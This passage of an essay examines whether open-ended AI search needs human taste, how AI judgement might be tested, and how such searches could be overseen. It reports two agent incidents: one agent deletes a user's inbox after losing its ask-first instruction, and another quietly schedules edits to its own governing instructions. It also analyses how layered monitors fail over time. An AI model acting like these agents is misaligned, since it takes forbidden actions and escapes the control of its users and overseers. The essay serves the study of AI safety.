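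A further objection is that artificial evolution has never matched natural evolution, but this is weak evidence that it needs human taste. In Tierra, a digital world from 1991, self-copying programs evolved into parasites, and then into hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. This was impressive for a world that began with one hand-written program, but nothing like the variety of nature followed. A lack of taste may be the reason, but such worlds are also tiny and run for a very short time. Enhanced POET had no model of what people like and was still producing new challenges when its runs ended, while many searches run by language models stalled.

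AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, looks like a much faster counterexample. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and without studying any human games. Its only reward was the result of each game, and it eventually beat the strongest programs of its day.

But people supplied the rules and the goal. Hughes and colleagues say that human observers can find such programs novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game". Suppose a machine invented board games by randomly changing the board size and how the pieces move. AlphaZero's method could learn to play many of them, but most would probably be dull, for instance because the first player always wins. Chess and Go survived centuries in which people dropped the games they didn't enjoy. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a machine doesn't need human taste to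 choose its moves, but it doesn't show whether a machine needs human taste to choose a game worth playing.

### Would it cost too much?

A weaker claim is that discovery without human taste is possible but would take far too many attempts to be practical. Zhang and colleagues, who include Clune, Stanley and Lehman, argue that people can sense potential without knowing where it leads because they draw on "eons of human experience". On this view, intuition summarizes many earlier attempts, most of them made by other people, so a search that uses it doesn't have to repeat them.

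Their example is a robot that has learned to handle delicate objects and is now trying to peel an egg. It has failed for a long time, so its measured learning progress is zero, and a program that follows learning progress would drop the task. Someone who knows about eggs and hands might think the robot was nearly ready and only needed more attempts. A robot following Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule of favouring whatever improved most recently would also give up on the egg, unless it had prior knowledge of which tasks tend to show progress late.

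A hypothetical example shows how much such judgement could shrink the search. Suppose a discovery lies ten steps away, and at each step only one of 100 possible variations leads towards it. That makes 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, possible paths. A judge who can narrow each set of 100 to the ten most promising, without losing the right one, leaves 10<sup>10</sup> paths, which is ten billion times fewer. The judge doesn't have to be especially clever to do this, since nine of the ten variations kept at each step are still wrong.

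If the judge wrongly discards the right variation one time in ten, the path survives all ten steps with a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. The judge is still worth using if its errors are random, because the search can try again. But if it always rejects one of the necessary steps, repeating the search will not help.

Human experts have blind spots. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the AI community overlooked the potential of deep neural networks for many years. The field recovered because researchers disagreed and some of them kept working on the unpopular idea. A search in which a single model makes every judgement lacks the protection of this disagreement.

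There is only modest direct evidence that a human sense of what is worthwhile shortens the search. OMNI's agents learned more in Crafter than agents that followed learning progress alone, but the researchers had filled the task list with repeats for the judge to reject. A search that uses human knowledge can still be long. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs and another program scores them. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing bins, according to Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

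A person who spent one second on each of a million candidates would need about 35 eight-hour days, so the practical debate is about models of human taste rather than people. A reasonably good model should save a great deal of effort in fields where people have long experience. In unexplored fields, the model has less experience to draw on, and the saving may disappear.

### Worthwhile to whom?

The third claim is that discoveries made without a human sense of worth wouldn't be worth having. Whether that is true depends on who would have them. When bacteria first released large amounts of oxygen, it poisoned much of the life around them. Animals that can't live without oxygen appeared much later. It would be odd to ask whether the oxygen was worthwhile apart from its effects on living things. The example also shows that those who benefit from a discovery may not exist when it is made.

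If the results have to be worth having to people, human interests must guide the selection at some point, but not necessarily during the search. Penicillin, silk and rubber evolved without regard for what people wanted, and people later found uses for them. A machine could likewise explore by its own criterion and leave people to pick out what they liked. The drawback is the effort of sorting through the results, which is a reason to use a model of human taste after all. People also wouldn't have found penicillin by reading a list of every molecule that evolution had produced.

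Some philosophers deny that value always depends on a valuer. Moral realists hold that ethical rules can be objective truths. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if this is right, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. But an objective standard of interest would need a separate argument, because a theorem can be morally harmless and still not worth anyone's time.

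Machines might also come to value things of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what a designer ultimately wants, the pressure that drives the search, and the desires of the agents it produces. For humans, the pressure was to survive and reproduce, and the desires include hunger and sexual attraction. These desires once served reproduction well, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. People also used reason to question their desires, and they built cultures that pursue knowledge and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth came from going beyond evolution's incentives in this way.

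According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), an autonomous system pursues the goals it was given, while an agent also develops new ones along the way. For example, an animal that learned to crack things open by watching its peers may start trying to open objects that none of them ever tried.

Early signs suggest that language models could pass on new practices of their own. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language-model agents developed languages that looked inscrutable at first, but new agents could learn them. Only fairly strong models could develop a language, although weaker ones could then learn it. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the foundations for a culture that accumulates over generations. A shared language falls far short of a shared sense of what is worth doing, but human culture also depends on language.

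Even if machines develop their own values, people may not share them. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Ecoffet and colleagues discuss, a system's ability to achieve goals is independent of which goals it has. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet's resources into paperclips, even though it can understand how trivial this is. Such a machine would have a sense of what is worthwhile, and would value its discoveries about making paperclips highly by that standard.

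### The charge of borrowing

Current language models seem to get their sense of what is interesting from people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that relying on this human sense has worked in practice, but they question how far it can go. They argue that material that teaches a person need not help a machine, because they learn differently and start with different knowledge. A beginner's book on a popular subject may be just what a student needs, yet add nothing to a model already trained on a hundred like it. The same model might benefit from thousands of dull exercises that no person would recommend to another.

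They acknowledge that all general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually agree about what is interesting. But people who hope to reach general intelligence through open-ended learning can't assume that today's models already have this universal sense. If they don't, a model that judges what is interesting by imitating people could steer the learner away from what it most needs.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue that language models have no privileged view of their own learning. A model asked whether a course in Estonian grammar would be worth taking can draw on what people have written about Estonian and about grammar courses, but it has no special access to the gaps in its own knowledge of Estonian or to how quickly further training would fill them. They therefore want systems that learn to predict their own progress. They cite MAGELLAN, a 2025 system that uses predictions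 of a language-model agent's learning progress to help it choose among many goals.

A machine that knew itself perfectly could still spend its time on the endless grids of coloured cells, because it could keep learning from them even though nobody else cared.

A natural reply to the charge that AI borrows its sense of what is interesting is that people borrow theirs too. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) study "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals, and contrast two traditions in psychology. Jean Piaget emphasised how children develop by exploring the physical world, while Lev Vygotsky emphasised the role of other people. In Vygotsky's account, a parent points things out, suggests plans and encourages a child, who later gives herself the same guidance, first out loud and then silently as inner speech.

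Most autotelic agents have followed Piaget, and Colas and colleagues think this explains the agents' limits. The agents' goals are mostly concrete, such as making the camera's view match a picture, and usually resemble effects they have already experienced. Language allows more abstract goals, such as sorting objects by size. It also helps an agent combine what it knows. For example, an agent that has learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table can often grasp green ones without further training. Colas and colleagues therefore propose raising agents within human culture, where they would pick up people's values and interests and use language to imagine goals beyond their own experience.

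This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a sense of what is worthwhile isn't real if it was learned from others. A mathematician who learned from her teachers which problems are beautiful still has taste. But she also spends years working on problems, finds some of the celebrated ones unfruitful, and changes her mind. The agents that Colas and colleagues propose would also act and learn in a world. A language model that only rates tasks for another learner, as in OMNI, has learned its sense of what is worthwhile from people but lacks the experience that could correct it.

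Language models may also have picked up only part of the human sense of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people on a task where both chose their own goals. The models differed from one another, and none matched the full range of human exploration. The paper warns against substituting them for people's sense of what is interesting.

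### How to tell borrowing from having

If people also inherit their taste, we can't use the origin of a system's taste to decide whether it has its own sense of what is worthwhile or only a borrowed one. It is better to look at what the system does with that taste, and three kinds of test would help.

A system with its own judgement should recognise promising work in a field that its training data doesn't cover. To test this, researchers could build an artificial branch of mathematics with unusual rules, have a model rank its early definitions, and let other people and programs develop all of them for a year. If the model has its own judgement, its ranking should predict which definitions prove fruitful. Existing results are mixed, since Gangloff's language-model judge did much better on theorems than on definitions.

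A borrowed opinion may stay the same whatever the results. To test for this, researchers could give a model a fashionable approach that they have secretly made useless and an unfashionable one that works, then check whether its preferences change with the results. They should also include a good approach that fails at first because of a poor experiment. A model that abandoned it immediately would be responding to results, but badly, like the agents that gave up on their research ideas within ten hours.

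Researchers could test whether a model can judge its own learning progress by training one copy further on chess and another on chemistry. Each copy would predict how much it would gain from a range of new lessons, and the researchers would then give it the lessons and measure the gains. If both copies make the same predictions, they are probably relying on a general idea of what is instructive. If their predictions differ in the same way as their measured gains, each copy is tracking something about itself. The researchers would also give each copy the other's test scores and have it predict the other's gains. A copy with real insight into its own learning should predict its own gains better than the other copy can.

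People would not do perfectly on any of these tests, so the researchers should run them on people too. A system could also pass some tests and fail others. For example, it might track its own progress perfectly but be unable to predict which discoveries would matter to anyone else.

For many purposes, people should want a model's sense of what is worthwhile to come from humans. A company that uses a model to look for useful materials has no reason to prefer a model with its own idea of a worthwhile material. Relying on a human sense becomes a limitation when the search goes beyond anything people have intuitions about, which is also where they would find it hardest to notice errors in the model's judgement.

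### Human criteria as a restraint

Human judgement might be needed for safety even if discovery could happen without it. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended search sets incentives and conditions, like the regulator of an economy, rather than specifying a product. Small changes to these incentives and conditions can have large effects much later.

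Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability follows from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition, so a safety check today may say little about what the system produces next year. They write the estimated risk of a future artefact A as

R<sub>t</sub>(A) = E[h(A) | M<sub>t</sub>]

where h is the harm the artefact does and M<sub>t</sub> is what the observer knows at time t. A safety certificate fails if one artefact's risk is below an agreed limit but a later one's is above it.

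The argument shows less than it seems to. An endless textbook keeps getting harder to predict without becoming dangerous, so novelty alone doesn't imply harm. The formula also uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artefacts, so it describes a danger she can already foresee rather than an unforeseen one, which is the worrying case. And an open-ended system must be learnable, so someone who keeps watching it gets better at predicting it. This is a reason to supervise it continuously instead of inspecting it once, as Sheth and colleagues also recommend.

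The examples come from OpenClaw, a popular software agent. One agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its memory, and it began deleting the inbox. The agent was doing an ordinary task, so this illustrates the risks of long-running agents more than those of open-ended search. Another agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. This is closer to the concern about open-ended search, because the agent was changing the instructions meant to guide it.

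One possible restraint is to let people choose what survives. This can work, as breeding shows: people turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads devastated the local wildlife and left the pest unaffected. Breeders chose the parents of every generation, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release, which suggests that human judgement restrains a search best when people apply it throughout.

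But the fox breeders selected for tameness, and if they had selected the most interesting foxes instead, they might have ended up with almost anything. Interesting discoveries can be dangerous. A new way to make a virus more contagious could be novel, instructive and fascinating to experts, so a model that imitated human interest perfectly might rate it highly. Human criteria can only restrain a search if they include a separate judgement about harm.

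That judgement is hard to apply in time. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark in which novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is hard because the usual way to find out what a behaviour does is to test it. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to behaviours already known to be safe, or limiting how much more complex each artefact can be than the last. Either restriction would probably also exclude some valuable discoveries.

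Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between freedom and control with two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on and who may know about it, and progress suffers badly. Sheth and colleagues go further, claiming that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, so that improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong. A program that searches for theorems on an isolated computer could probably run twice as fast without becoming noticeably more dangerous. Sheth and colleagues do accept that the right balance depends on the application, and that art and games can tolerate more freedom than drug discovery.

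Sheth and colleagues also consider the view that open-ended systems might make AI safer. On this view, groups of agents may learn to cooperate without anyone forcing them to, and open-ended search is good at finding inputs that make other models misbehave, so developers can fix those problems. Sheth and colleagues accept the second benefit but reply that the same search can also produce failures nobody anticipated. They also argue that good behaviour in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, loosely constrained run. Other critics doubt that anyone can enforce limits on such systems, or fear that caution will delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that studying the risks early could prevent both harmful failures and excessive regulation later.

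A model of human taste is also an imperfect restraint because the taste can change. Sheth and colleagues worry that people who see a constant stream of machine-made artefacts may gradually adapt their preferences to them. If developers then retrain the judge on new human ratings, as Zhang and colleagues suggest to counter Goodhart's law, the judge will learn preferences that the system helped to form. This needn't be bad, since people's tastes have always changed in response to new art and science, but it weakens the idea that human judgement is a fixed standard outside the search.

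The volume of artefacts is a more immediate problem. Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight, in which automatic monitors that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to better judges, and eventually to people. But even a small error rate adds up over an endless process. If the monitors miss one dangerous artefact in a thousand, the chance that they catch all of the first thousand dangerous artefacts is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as more appear. The overseers would have to keep improving, or the system would have to produce dangerous artefacts less and less often. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and may be open-ended themselves, but people would then need a way to check those too.
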